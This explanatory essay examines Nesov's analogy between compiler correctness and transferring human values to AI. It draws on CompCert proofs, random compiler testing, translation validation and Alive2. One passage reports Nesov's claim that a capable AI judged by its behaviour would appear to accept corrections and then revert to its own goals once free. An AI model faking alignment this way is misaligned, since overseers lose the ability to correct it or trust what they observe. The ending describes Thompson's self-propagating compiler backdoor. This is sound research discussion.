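# Meaning-preserving translation as a model for transferring human values to AI

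## What is the idea, and where did it come from?

Meaning-preserving translation turns a text in one formal language into a text in another that does the same thing. Compilers do this when they turn human-written code into instructions for a processor, and computer scientists have worked out what it takes to prove that a compiler does it correctly. A few writers on AI safety have used this kind of translation as a model for the harder task of giving human values to an artificial intelligence.

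This version of the idea comes from Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. On 15 March 2010 an anonymous user posted a short proposal there for splitting up the problem of "Friendly AI", the forum's name for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. Readers voted the post down, but it started a long argument in the comments. One commenter, rwallace, argued that the real difficulty was getting machines to understand what people mean. Nesov answered that such understanding was neither sufficient nor necessary. He added, in brackets, that a person can translate a program into another machine language without knowing what the program does, or even being able to know, and still be sure that the result will do exactly the same thing. By analogy, the builders of an AI have to pass on human values as humans already have them, but don't first have to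 work out what those values are.

Others on the forum also wanted to keep the designers' own theory of value out of the machine. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI's goals would come from what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Nesov's remark offered a precedent for that attitude from a field in which people pass things on faithfully without understanding their content.

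### Programs, compilers and preference

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. For example, a program might read a number, double it, add 30 and print the result. A programmer writes it in a language people can read, but the processor runs only its own numeric instructions, so a compiler has to translate it. The original program is called the source, and the translation is called the target. If the processor has no instruction for doubling, the compiler can use one that adds the number to itself. The target then has different instructions from the source but prints the same results.

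To be confident that two programs give "the same answers", we need a semantics, which is a definition of what each program in a language does. The semantics of the source language defines what doubling does to a number, the semantics of the machine language defines what adding does, and the compiler's substitution is correct because the two agree. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its semantics defines each program's observable behaviour, which includes whether the program stops, runs forever or goes wrong (by reading past the end of a list, say) and the inputs and outputs it exchanges with the outside world.

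None of this depends on what the program is for. Doubling a number and adding 30 roughly converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but neither compiling the program nor checking the compiler requires knowing that. Leroy gives the general reason. A specification, which states what the program ought to do, can be treated as a condition on observable behaviour. If the source program never goes wrong, and every behaviour of the target program is also a possible behaviour of the source, then any condition that holds for all the source's behaviours also holds for all the target's. One proof about the compiler therefore covers every purpose that people can express this way, including purposes nobody has thought of yet.

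Meaning preservation does not cover a purpose that depends on something the semantics leaves out, such as how many seconds the program takes. A faithful translation also keeps the original program's mistakes. For an oven at 200 °C, the rule of thumb gives 430 °F instead of the correct 392 °F, and the compiled program will still print 430.

Nesov wanted to hand on an agent's "preference", his word for what the agent would want after full reflection with unlimited computing power. The word does not mean what a person likes, asks for or chooses, and people can be wrong about their own preference. Another commenter, whpearson, asked whether a religious believer with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. Nesov replied that preference in his sense had no obvious tie to likes, wants or beliefs, so such a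 change of mind need not disturb it.

Nesov compared preference to the semantics of a program. A programmer can have the complete text of a program and still be unable to tell what it will do, since no general method settles such questions for every program, but there is still a fact about what it will do. On this view, a person's preference is likewise a fact about how the person works, whether or not anyone can discover it. A commenter called andreas pointed out that Nesov had said a system's goals are what the system does, yet people often do things that don't serve their goals. Nesov answered that "what the system does" includes all the processes inside it, and that its outward actions can fall short of its preference. This answer preserves the definition but leaves open which inner processes count.

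### The proposal in steps

Nesov never set the argument out in full. Assembled from his comments, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone can translate a program correctly without knowing what the program does or what it is for.
2. This is possible because correctness is a relation between source and target, which the semantics of the two languages define and in which the program's purpose plays no part.
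3. Human beings already have a preference, and something about them determines it, as the text of a program determines what the program will do.
4. There is some way of carrying this preference over to an AI, and people can establish that it works without knowing what the preference contains.
5. An AI with the same preference would work out for itself what that preference implies, including for a future that no human can foresee.

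Therefore people can build an AI that acts on human preference without first understanding that preference.

Compilers are evidence for the claims about programs, but not for the claims that humans have a preference of the required kind and that a translator for it could exist. The idea depends mostly on those last two claims.

The argument is also easy to overrate because "understanding" can have four different objects: what the program will do, what its purpose is, the source and target languages, and the translator. Compiler writers can do without the first two. But "does the same thing" has no meaning without a semantics for each language, and Leroy takes both semantics as given before any proof begins. Somebody must also understand the translator well enough to know that it is correct. An unproved compiler will do if a separate checker, itself proved correct, examines every output and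 rejects whatever it cannot confirm, but then somebody has to understand the checker.

In another LessWrong discussion, Nesov used a simpler version of the example. To run a program on a faster computer, one copies its machine code and makes sure the new machine interprets it correctly; what the program does is irrelevant. A critic replied that this assumes a lot, since someone who had never heard of an algorithm and could not tell which part of an object was the computer and which was the program would have to study the object first. Nesov partly agreed. He said one would need to study how such computers work in general, but not how to change the background colour in a word processor running on one. In the human case, that meant studying neurons rather than the beliefs a brain holds. He therefore accepted that the languages must be understood, but did not show that knowledge of neurons would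 provide a semantics for preference.

### The argument with rwallace

The disagreement in the 2010 thread began when Nesov claimed that a machine needs only to share human goals, and that once it does, the theoretical problem is solved even if the machine is no smarter than a cockroach. A machine that understood people perfectly might still prefer to use their atoms for something else. rwallace objected that a cockroach-level machine could not share human goals because it would lack the machinery to understand them, even in theory. Its builders would have to give it detailed instructions, as programmers do now. Nesov replied that people understand their own goals very poorly but have them anyway.

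That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an agent must be able to state its goals in order to have them. But it doesn't fully answer rwallace, whose point was about capacity. A processor can run a program without understanding its purpose, but only if it has enough memory and the right instructions. A machine meant to run on human preference would presumably have similar requirements.

The next dispute was over how to establish trust in a translator. rwallace pointed out that programmers test and debug a compiler on progressively harder programs before it can handle a complex one. He argued that an AI, being astronomically more difficult than a compiler, would need gradual development even more. Nesov thought a representative set of trivial test cases would be enough for the translator to then handle a giant program correctly on the first try. He later explained that the translator need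 not be complex just because the program is, since some languages have only a handful of constructs and can still express programs of any size. His examples were the lambda calculus, a notation that builds everything out of functions, and stripped-down variants of the language Lisp. If the translator handles each construct correctly, he reasoned, the length of the program doesn't matter. rwallace replied that anyone who tries to use the lambda calculus for anything runs into enough trouble to dispel the idea of success on the first try. Nesov did not understand this objection, and they did not resolve the dispute.

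CompCert lends some support to each of them. Its proof holds for every program the compiler accepts, however large, without a series of ever harder tests, which is the kind of guarantee Nesov said was available. But getting that guarantee required a proof. Leroy observes that compilers have bugs despite intensive testing, and that several translations the compiler literature often treats as obvious were surprisingly tricky to prove correct. The work had gone on for five years when he described it.

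Nesov had already given reasons why testing would not settle the matter for an AI. A capable system that expects its makers to judge it by its behaviour will act as if their corrections were changing its goals, then return to its own goals once they let it act freely. People also do not know what their preference is and would not recognise it in the finished product. Anyone can check the temperature program by hand, but there is no known correct answer against which to check a translation of preference. The case for a translator of preference would therefore have to rest almost entirely on knowledge of how it works and of the languages it translates between.

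Nesov had made his claim about testing conditional on well-specified languages, which can be translated operation by operation. He put most real-life failures down to wrong or unclear specifications. rwallace replied that by this standard nothing in the world is well specified, not even pure mathematics. "Bullshit," wrote Nesov, who thought such a universal statement was bound to be false somewhere. CompCert's source language, Clight, is a counterexample, because it has a formally defined semantics. But Leroy and his collaborators had to supply that semantics. The official C standard leaves some operations with undefined behaviour, meaning that it places no requirement on the result, and the definition of Clight specifies what happens in such cases. People were free to settle these cases by decision because they had invented C. They did not invent the form in which humans hold their preference,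 so clarifying it by decision might change the preference that the translation was supposed to preserve.

rwallace also protested that the human mind differs from the programs compilers handle in more than size. At this point Nesov made his concession. The weakness of the analogy, he said, is that it cannot by itself justify the conclusions it suggests about preference, though it can still illustrate them. This seems right, and it limits both sides. Showing that minds are unlike programs does not refute Nesov, whose case would have to stand on other grounds anyway, and no amount of success with compilers can prove him correct. The example does retain one use as an argument. Anybody who holds, as a general rule, that people can't faithfully pass on what they do not understand has to give up the rule.

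The two later discussed whether humans have anything to translate. rwallace thought they did not, or at least nothing as precise as an ordering of all possible states of the world. rwallace argued that people's choices violate transitivity (they may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), that people accept ethical limits on how they get what they want, and that they seek out experiences and arguments that will change their minds. Nesov agreed that people are inconsistent and change, but asked whether this was good. He considered whatever judgement a person would make about that to be part of what "preference" meant. rwallace preferred to develop any such machine in stages, building in constraints on its conduct as its abilities grew, and thought that searching for a perfect statement of its goals was a hopeless gamble. Nesov gave up on the conversation soon afterwards.

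The analogy leaves open what in a human being corresponds to the text of a program. Nesov had the beginnings of an answer in what he called syntactic preference, an ordering of an agent's possible strategies that makes no reference to the outside world, but participants in the thread did not develop it far. If there is such a text, it is unclear who would write its semantics, or how anyone would tell a correct semantics from a mistaken one. It is also unclear whether people could trust a single translation without trusting the translator, or check it piece by piece, when the pieces belong to a mind. Two other open questions are whether the preference would survive if the AI came to describe the world in terms no human has used, and how much would be lost if the translation were slightly wrong.

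## How is a compiler proved to preserve meaning?

A compiler correctness proof has to cover infinitely many programs with a finite argument. The method is easiest to see in a small compiler whose source language contains only whole numbers, addition and multiplication. CompCert's proof uses the same idea on a much larger scale.

### A complete proof for a small compiler

Suppose a compiler translates the expression (2 + 3) × 4 for a machine that keeps its numbers in a stack, a pile that it can reach only from the top. The machine has three instructions. "Push n" puts the number n on top, "add" replaces the top two numbers with their sum, and "multiply" replaces the top two with their product.

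The compiler follows one rule for each kind of expression. For a number n it writes "push n". For a sum it writes the code for the left part, then the code for the right part, then "add". Products work the same way, with "multiply" at the end. For (2 + 3) × 4 this gives five instructions:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| push 2 | 2 |
| push 3 | 3, 2 |
| add | 5 |
| push 4 | 4, 5 |
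| multiply | 20 |

The answer is right, but this is only one test. A proof about all expressions needs a semantics for each language. The description of the three instructions, together with the rule that the machine carries them out in order, is the semantics of the target. For the source, a function called "value" gives the meaning of each expression:

```
value(n)     = n
value(a + b) = value(a) + value(b)
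value(a × b) = value(a) × value(b)
```

On the left of each line, + and × are symbols in a program. On the right they are the ordinary operations of arithmetic.

The lemma to prove is that, for every expression e and every stack s, running the compiled code for e on s ends with value(e) on top of s and s itself unchanged. The proof is by induction, which means proving the lemma for the simplest expressions and then showing that it holds for a compound expression whenever it holds for the parts.

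If e is a number n, its code is the single instruction "push n". Running this on s puts n on top of s, and n is the value of e.

If e is a sum a + b, suppose the lemma holds for a and for b. The machine starts with s and runs the code for a, which leaves value(a) on top of s. It then runs the code for b, starting from this taller stack. Since the lemma for b holds for every stack, the machine ends up with value(b) on top of value(a) on top of s. The "add" instruction replaces the top two numbers with their sum, which is value(e) by definition.

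The argument for a product is the same, with "multiply" in place of "add". Every expression consists of numbers joined by finitely many additions and multiplications, so the lemma holds for all expressions.

The lemma covers every stack because an attempt to prove it only for an empty stack would fail at b, whose code starts with the value of a already on the stack. Covering every stack makes the lemma stronger but easier to prove. It also guarantees that the code for one part of a calculation never changes numbers that another part has left on the stack.

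### What the first provers had to know

*Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions* (McCarthy and Painter, 1967) gave the first proof of this kind. *Compiling a 50-Year Journey* (Hutton and Bahr, 2017) calls it the first paper on compiler verification. The source expressions contained constants, variables and a single operation, +. The target machine, which Leroy later incorrectly described as a stack machine, had a single working register, the accumulator, and numbered registers for storage. The compiler takes a number t and stores intermediate results only in registers from t upwards. It turns (x + 3) + (x + (y + 2)) into thirteen instructions.

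Their theorem is that the compiled code leaves the value of the expression in the accumulator and changes no storage register below t. The second condition corresponds to the undisturbed stack in the small example. Without it, the code for the right side of a sum might overwrite the result of the left side.

To write their proof, McCarthy and Painter had to know every way of building an expression, every instruction of the machine, and which operation in one language matched which in the other. They could write it without knowing which expressions people would compile, what the variables stood for or why anyone wanted the answer. The proof assumes that the + of the source and the "add" of the machine are the same operation, but it uses no property of that operation, not even that a + b equals b + a.

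So Nesov's point about ignorance applies even more widely than he stated. A translator's builders don't need to know what a program's basic operations do, as long as they know that the two languages share them. But the proof does not establish that the languages share them. A real processor has a largest number it can hold, so its addition does not always match the addition of arithmetic, and someone has to deal with that difference before the theorem applies. To prove by induction that a translation preserves preferences, the builders would need a list of the ways human preferences are built from simpler elements, and a matching construction in the AI for each.

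McCarthy and Painter also listed seven changes needed to add multiplication, the last of which was a new case in the proof that exactly parallels the case for sums. This fits Nesov's picture of a translator that handles a language one construct at a time. But they also wanted to add conditional expressions, sequences of assignments and "go to" statements, which make a program jump to another place in its code, and they expected these to require a complete revision of the formalism. The proof for a sum relies on the machine finishing the code for the left part before starting on the right. A jump can break that order, which shows how a new kind of construct can undermine all the cases already in the proof.

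### Two routes to one meaning

In the Stanford thesis *Correctness of Translations of Programming Languages*, Morris (1972) expressed compiler correctness as a square diagram. The top corners are the source and target languages, and the bottom corners are the meanings of programs in each. The compiler maps source programs to target programs along the top, and a semantics on each side maps programs to their meanings. Along the bottom, a decoding function maps target meanings back to source meanings.

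A compiler is correct if the square "commutes", meaning that both routes from a source program to its source meaning give the same result. The left side of the square takes the expression (2 + 3) × 4 directly to 20. The longer route first compiles the expression into five instructions. Their meaning is the operation of putting 20 on top of a stack, which is then decoded to 20. Later researchers mostly took the diagram from a conference paper that Morris published in 1973, though Janssen, in *Algebraic translations, correctness and algebraic compiler construction*, also finds it in slightly earlier work.

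Thatcher, Wagner and Wright, in *More on Advice on Structuring Compilers and Proving Them Correct*, reversed the bottom arrow of Morris's square, so that an encoding function maps source meanings to target meanings. Janssen argues that this allows incorrect compilers to pass. For example, a source language might have positive and negative numbers and multiplication, while the target ignores minus signs. In the source, (−2) × 3 means −6, which encodes as 6, and the compiled program also gives 6. The reversed square commutes for every such product, even though the compiler discards the signs. With Morris's arrow, the square cannot commute, because a decoding function would have to map 6 to both 6 and −6.

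Thatcher and colleagues report an even simpler case from Barry Rosen. If every target program has the same meaning, the reversed square commutes automatically. Rosen suggested also requiring different source meanings to have different encodings. Thatcher and colleagues were not sure this was necessary, and Janssen thinks it is the wrong fix. Some computers of the 1970s had two representations of zero, +0 and −0. A compiler for such a machine can be correct even though no single encoding of zero matches everything it produces.

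A proof that a translation preserves preferences would also have to run in the right direction. A translation that turned every human preference into complete indifference would pass the encoding version of the test. The decoding version is stricter because it requires that the human preference be recoverable, at least in principle, from the AI's.

### CompCert's theorem

Real C programs can run forever, exchange data with the outside world and crash, so "has the same value" is no longer an adequate definition of correctness. A usable definition lets the target have fewer observable behaviours than the source, and lets it run safely where the source would not. Leroy rejects requiring exactly the same behaviours as too strong to be usable. C often leaves open the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, and a compiler has to pick one. A compiler may also delete a division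 whose result nobody uses, and if the program would have divided by zero there, the compiled version no longer crashes.

The theorem Leroy proved for CompCert applies to any source program S, target program C and behaviour B that does not involve going wrong. If the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, and S has behaviour B, then C has behaviour B.

The theorem gives no guarantee for source programs that go wrong, which is how CompCert's semantics classifies most undefined behaviour. It also doesn't guarantee that the compiler will produce any code. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program with an error message would count as verified, though useless. The proof rules out only silent mistakes. By the same standard, a verified translator of human preferences might reject every person's preferences.

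A weaker goal would be to preserve only a program's purpose, as stated in its specification. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, gives the example of a program whose specification is "print a prime number". If the source prints 7 and the compiled version prints 11, the compiled version meets the specification but the program's meaning has changed. A compiler that had to respect only the specification would have more freedom to optimise, but changing the specification could mean redoing the proof. Nesov's proposal adopts the stricter goal of preserving meaning. Builders who do not know what a preference contains cannot tell a harmless substitution, like 11 for 7, from a disastrous one.

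The whole development came to 42,000 lines in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and took about three person-years. About 14 percent of the lines define the compiler, 10 percent define the semantics of its languages, and the remaining 76 percent are the correctness proof. Morris had warned that proofs about programs become as incomprehensible as large programs, and at this length a mechanical check is the only practical way to be sure of every step.

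### Forward and backward simulation

CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each of which makes a limited change and has its own proof. The standard proof technique is simulation. The prover defines a relation between states of the source program and states of the target program, where a state includes the current position in the code and the contents of memory. The relation must hold when both programs start. The prover then shows that whenever the source takes a step from a related state, the target can take matching steps, with the same inputs and outputs, to reach another related state. Repeating this argument for each step shows that the target matches the source over the whole run.

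Leroy calls defining this relation the gist of such a proof, and illustrates it with the pass that assigns variables to the processor's registers. A program can use any number of variables, but a processor has few registers, so variables have to share. The correct relation requires a variable and its register to have the same value only while the variable is "live", meaning that the program may still read its current value. Requiring them to agree at all times would be too strict, because a register shared by two variables can hold the value of only one of them. Once Leroy had defined the relation this way, the rest of the proof was a routine check of each kind of instruction.

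A compiler can work out from a program's text which variables are live. Transferring a person's values to an AI would similarly require knowing which differences between the brain and the AI can safely be ignored, but nobody has a method for determining that from the brain.

A forward simulation follows the steps of the source program and finds matching steps in the target, which shows that the target can do whatever the source does. Users of a compiler need the converse, that the source could have done whatever the target does. A backward simulation shows this by starting from the steps of the target and finding matching steps in the source.

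The difference between forward and backward simulation can be serious. Suppose a source program always prints 430, while a faulty target chooses at random between printing 430 and erasing the disk. A forward simulation exists because the target can always match the source by printing 430, but there is no backward simulation because nothing the source does matches erasing the disk.

Backward simulations are harder to construct. One step in the source often becomes several instructions in the target, and partway through them the target may be in a state that matches no source state. Leroy avoids this problem by relying on the target being deterministic, so it has only one possible behaviour for given inputs. If the source does not go wrong, it has some acceptable behaviour B. By the forward simulation, the target also has behaviour B. Since B is the target's only behaviour, the source allows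 everything the target does.

The current proof still works this way. CompCert's *Module Compiler*, the file that joins the separate proofs, chains forward simulations through 21 passes. It then turns the result into a backward simulation, using a proof that the assembly language is deterministic apart from input from the outside world. C leaves the order of evaluation open, so the compiler first chooses one order, and a separate backward simulation covers that choice.

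Programs with several threads sharing memory do not fit this scheme easily, since the threads can take turns in many different orders. Leroy listed them as future work. An AI that acts partly at random would raise a similar problem, because a forward simulation would show that it can act on the preference it has received, but not that it will. Its builders could make it deterministic by treating the random numbers as inputs, but they would then have to show that the simulation holds for every possible sequence of them.

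### What random testing found

Most compilers have no such proof, and their developers rely on testing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years looking for compiler bugs that ordinary testing misses. They built Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. Each program prints a checksum, a single number that summarises the final values of its main variables. If two versions of the same program print different checksums, at least one compiler has a bug, and it is usually the one that disagrees with the majority.

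This is another way of checking a translation without understanding what is being translated. The programs had no purpose, and the researchers could not predict what any of them should print. They did need to know C in detail, because compilers can disagree without any of them being wrong if a program has more than one correct result. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, in which a compiler may choose among several options, and Csmith had to keep all of these from affecting the result. The method also depends on having several compilers written independently by different people. Yang and colleagues never saw a majority agree on a wrong answer, but they acknowledged that they would miss a mistake that every compiler shared.

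The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, distributed with Ubuntu Linux, incorrectly compiled a tiny function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

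CompCert did much better, though it had bugs. Yang and colleagues found six that made it silently produce wrong code, all in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of that part. Two other bugs appeared when a program needed a very large block of memory, and CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too big for the 16 bits available. The proof was valid, but CompCert's semantics for the target language left out the size limit on the assumption that the assembler, which runs next, would catch such numbers, and it did.

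CompCert had none of the errors in the middle stages of compilation that Csmith found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that the proof worked as intended. The testing also showed that mistakes can survive in code the proof doesn't cover and in the definitions it relies on.

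Campbell's *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C* presents a version of CompCert's source semantics that a computer can run, so people can also test the definition itself with existing C test programs. This works because programmers already know what those programs should do. A mistake in a semantics for human preference would be harder to find, and there might be no later step, like a compiler's assembler, to catch the result.

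### Would trivial test cases be enough?

In the 2010 thread, Nesov trusted a representative set of trivial test cases, and rwallace eventually told him to come back after writing a non-trivial compiler. The results of Yang and colleagues support rwallace's side for compilers built the usual way.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues ran Csmith for 24 hours at each of several program sizes and counted the distinct crash errors it triggered. Programs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, averaging about 81 kilobytes, triggered the most (a token is a single word or symbol of code). Yang and colleagues suggest that larger tests spend less time starting the compiler and also contain more combinations of language features. Only the second explanation counts against Nesov, and the experiment does not separate the two.

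Their coverage measurements are harder for him to explain away. GCC's own test suite ran 75.13 percent of the compiler's lines. Adding 10,000 random programs raised this only to 75.58 percent, yet random programs kept exposing bugs the suite had missed. Many of those bugs were probably in code that the existing tests had run without triggering them.

The most common cause of these bugs was an optimisation with a faulty check on whether it was safe to apply. A version of LLVM, for instance, shortened the condition "x equals 0 or x is less than −3" to "x is less than −3", which gives the wrong answer when x is 0. The shortening is correct when the first number is smaller than the second. LLVM checked this by comparing 0 with −3 as if both were unsigned, which turns −3 into a huge positive number, so the check passed. Separate tests of "equals", "or" and "less than" would not have revealed the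 bug. Campbell makes the general point that compiler bugs can escape testing when they appear only in source code of a particular shape.

Nesov's claim has some support. Compiler developers ignore bug reports based on enormous random programs, so Yang and colleagues had to cut each failing program down to a small one before reporting wrong code. Many of these bugs therefore have a fairly trivial test case, but it is hard to know beforehand which trivial cases to include. Someone who could choose a representative set would already have a good idea of where the translator might fail.

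Nesov was also thinking of a simple translator, whereas many of the bugs were in optimisations. With optimisation turned off, 4 of the bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM still appeared. But GCC and LLVM are complicated even without optimisation, so the small compiler at the start of this section is a fairer test of his idea. It treats every sum in the same way, whatever the sum contains, so a few well-chosen examples might seem enough to show that it preserves meaning.

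A few small tests can show that the translator is correct for all programs only if we also know that it handles each construct the same way wherever it occurs, and that the machine has no limit that a larger program could reach. Suppose the machine's stack had room for just eight numbers. Every short test would pass, but a sum of nine ones, written as 1 + (1 + (1 + …)), would fail, because the machine has to push all nine before it can add any of them. CompCert had a real problem of this kind with large blocks of memory, where a limit of the machine showed up only above a certain size. The tests themselves cannot establish either fact. Establishing them requires examining the translator and the machine's semantics, which is already most of the work of an induction proof.

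## Can one translation be checked without trusting the translator?

A proof like CompCert's covers every program the compiler accepts, but only for one version of the compiler, so developers who change the compiler have to redo the proof. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman objected that this tends to freeze a compiler's design, and proposed checking the compiler's output instead of proving the compiler correct. After every run, a second program compares the source with the target and tries to prove that this target is correct. The idea seems at first to suit human preference well, because the builders of an AI might need only one correct translation, while a compiler has to handle millions of programs.

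### How translation validation works

Pnueli and colleagues split the second program into two parts, an analyser and a small proof checker. The analyser reads the source and the target and looks for a proof of refinement, meaning that every run of the target, as seen from outside, is one the source allows. If it finds a proof, it writes out every step for the checker to verify. If it finds a mismatch, it produces a counterexample, a scenario where the target does something the source would not. Mistakes in the compiler or the analyser are tolerable because the checker will reject a faulty proof. The checker has to be correct, so its designers kept it simple enough to verify almost by reading it.

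The example is a program that reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads another number. The source, written in SIGNAL, a language for control systems, does each count in a single step. The C translation takes several small steps. Partway through these, its variables match nothing in the source, but they all match at one point near the end of each round. The analyser's proof is a backward simulation that compares the two programs only at that point.

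No general method can find a point at which to compare a source program with its translation and the right way to match their variables. Pnueli and colleagues could automate the search because they knew how the code generator worked and that all the C programs it produced had the same kind of loop. They advised building a separate validator for each translator. Their validator doesn't assume that the translator is correct, but designing it required knowing how the translator works. They also asked in what sense a target could implement its source if there were no points at which to compare them. Someone checking a translation of a person's preferences into an AI would have to specify when to compare the AI with the person and which features of each should match.

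Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the method to GCC without any help from the compiler. His validator compared the program before and after each pass and inferred what the pass had probably done. It then listed paired points in the two versions, with the variables that had to be equal at each pair. The validator was 10,500 lines of code, about as long as a typical GCC pass, and it could check most of the optimisations GCC made within single functions while compiling the Linux kernel and GCC itself. It also raised false alarms, where it failed to verify a correct translation. For some optimisations this happened in about 10 percent of functions.

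Necula found that the validator needed the same rules of algebra and memory as the compiler. One of GCC's rules was that writing to an array never changes an unrelated variable. This is false if a program writes past the end of the array, but the validator used the same rule and would have accepted the translation. That is reasonable for C, which leaves the behavior of such writes undefined. If a translator of preferences and its validator shared a false assumption, it would also go unnoticed.

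### A small example

Compilers often replace x × 2 with a shift, which moves every binary digit of x one place to the left and puts a 0 at the end. On a machine whose numbers have eight binary digits, the values run from 0 to 255, and anything larger wraps round. For this replacement, the checker must prove the following formula:

```
for every x from 0 to 255:   (x × 2) mod 256 = shift(x)
```

To prove this, we write x as 128b + r, where b is the leftmost digit (0 or 1) and r is the value of the other seven digits. Multiplying by 2 gives 256b + 2r, which wraps round to 2r. The shift pushes b off the end and doubles r, which also gives 2r. For instance, 200 × 2 is 400, which wraps round to 144, and shifting 200 also gives 144.

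An automatic validator usually searches for an x that makes the two sides differ. If it can show that no such x exists, the replacement is correct. If the compiler had mistakenly shifted by two places, the search would find x = 1, for which the source gives 2 and the target gives 4.

Equality is too strict a test when the source leaves something open. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give the example of a source function that divides x by y and a target function that does the same, except that it returns 8888 when y is 0. Division by zero is undefined behaviour in the source, so the target may return anything in that case. The reverse translation would be wrong, because it would replace a definite answer with undefined behaviour. The formula for refinement therefore runs in one direction:

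```
for every input I and output O:
    if the target can produce O from I,
    then the source can produce O from I,
         or the source's behaviour on I is undefined
```

Even replacing one way of doubling a number with another can fail this test. In LLVM's internal language, a variable that was never assigned a value may have a different value each time the program reads it. If x is such a variable, x × 2 reads it once and always gives an even number, but x + x reads it twice and might add 3 and 4 to give 7. A compiler may therefore replace x + x with x × 2, but may not replace x × 2 with x + x.

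### What Alive2 finds and misses

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a validator that turns LLVM's optimisations into formulas like these and passes them to Z3, a solver that looks for values making a formula true or proves that none exist. The validator's designers wanted to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs. It checks one function at a time, covers only a limited number of rounds of each loop, and stops when it runs out of time or memory.

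The Alive2 team ran the tool on LLVM's own test suite, which LLVM was already passing, and found 121 refinement failures. Fifteen of these came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that were meant to fail. The team reported 47 bugs, and developers had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper came out. The existing tests had missed these bugs because they mostly checked for rough signs of success, such as a shift instruction in the output, and not whether the output was right for every input.

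To see what Alive2 misses, Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 randomly chosen bug reports filed by other people. Alive2 caught 29. Of the other seven, one involved an infinite loop and one appeared only after about 65,000 rounds of a loop. Alive2 missed the remaining five because it wrongly assumed that calling another function leaves certain variables unchanged. Coverage of ordinary software was low. While compiling the database program SQLite, LLVM changed about 12,200 functions in ways that Alive2 tried to check. Alive2 proved 2,314 of the changes correct and found 38 failures. In most of the remaining cases, it ran out of time or encountered a feature it did not support.

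The researchers also found that one LLVM instruction had at least five possible meanings when a value was invalid, and that different parts of the compiler were using different ones. They insisted that LLVM follow a single semantics, though not necessarily their own, and helped its developers agree on one. A validator for preferences might be similarly useful by showing that two parts of a system interpret the same human judgement differently, though it could not show which interpretation was right.

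### Why no checker is perfect

Better engineering could fix many of Alive2's gaps, but no program can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. The proof starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop.

Take any program P that reads no input and prints nothing. Let A be a program that prints 1, and B a program that runs P and then prints 1. If P stops, A and B do the same thing. If P runs forever, B never prints anything. We could therefore use a perfect equivalence checker to determine whether any such P stops.

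Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such a program H existed, somebody could write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H's answer about D would be wrong either way. Checking refinement is no easier, since B refines A only if P stops.

Every validator for a full programming language must sometimes give a wrong answer or none. It can be safe if it rejects every translation it cannot prove correct, though it will then reject some correct ones. The translator can make validation easier by supplying a proof, because checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. Necula suggested that compilers could output their own lists of paired points for this purpose.

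Language models can now write such proofs. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write proofs for LLVM optimisations and checked them with Lean, a proof checker similar to Coq. On 148 test cases, the system proved all 74 correct optimisations and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. Many of its proofs hold for numbers of any length, and its proofs about loops cover any number of iterations. One optimisation relied on the fact that dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x. Alive2 had not finished checking this for 32-digit binary numbers after two hours, while the new system needed less than six minutes. So far, the system handles only whole-number operations and a few simple kinds of loop.

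Nobody has to trust GPT-5.5, because the system accepts a proof only if the model has left the theorem and both programs unchanged, filled every gap and added no assumptions. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues more generally that it does not matter if an AI model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker will reject it.

This makes undecidability a smaller obstacle for preferences than it might seem. The builders would need a proof for only one pair of human and AI, not a checker that works for every possible pair, and an untrusted AI could look for that proof. But they would first have to write down the theorem, which requires a semantics for the human side.

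### What people still have to trust

Even a proof that passes every check relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what people think it means. Alive2's trusted base includes about 23,000 lines of its own code, the part of LLVM that reads programs, and Z3. While building Alive2, its developers found six bugs that made Z3 give wrong answers.

CompCert has a trusted base too. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) looked for places where an error could still lead to incorrect code. These include the models of the source and target languages and the techniques CompCert uses to call unproven outside algorithms. Running a program written in Coq also requires "extraction", which converts it into an ordinary programming language. In *Œuf*, Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues point out that this large,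 complicated process is part of the trusted base, and built a verified compiler that can replace it for part of Coq's language.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the best-known warning about this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. When it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts the code that adds the back door and the code that passes both tricks on to the next version. Someone can then delete both from the compiler's source, and each new version will still contain them, so reading the source won't reveal the problem.

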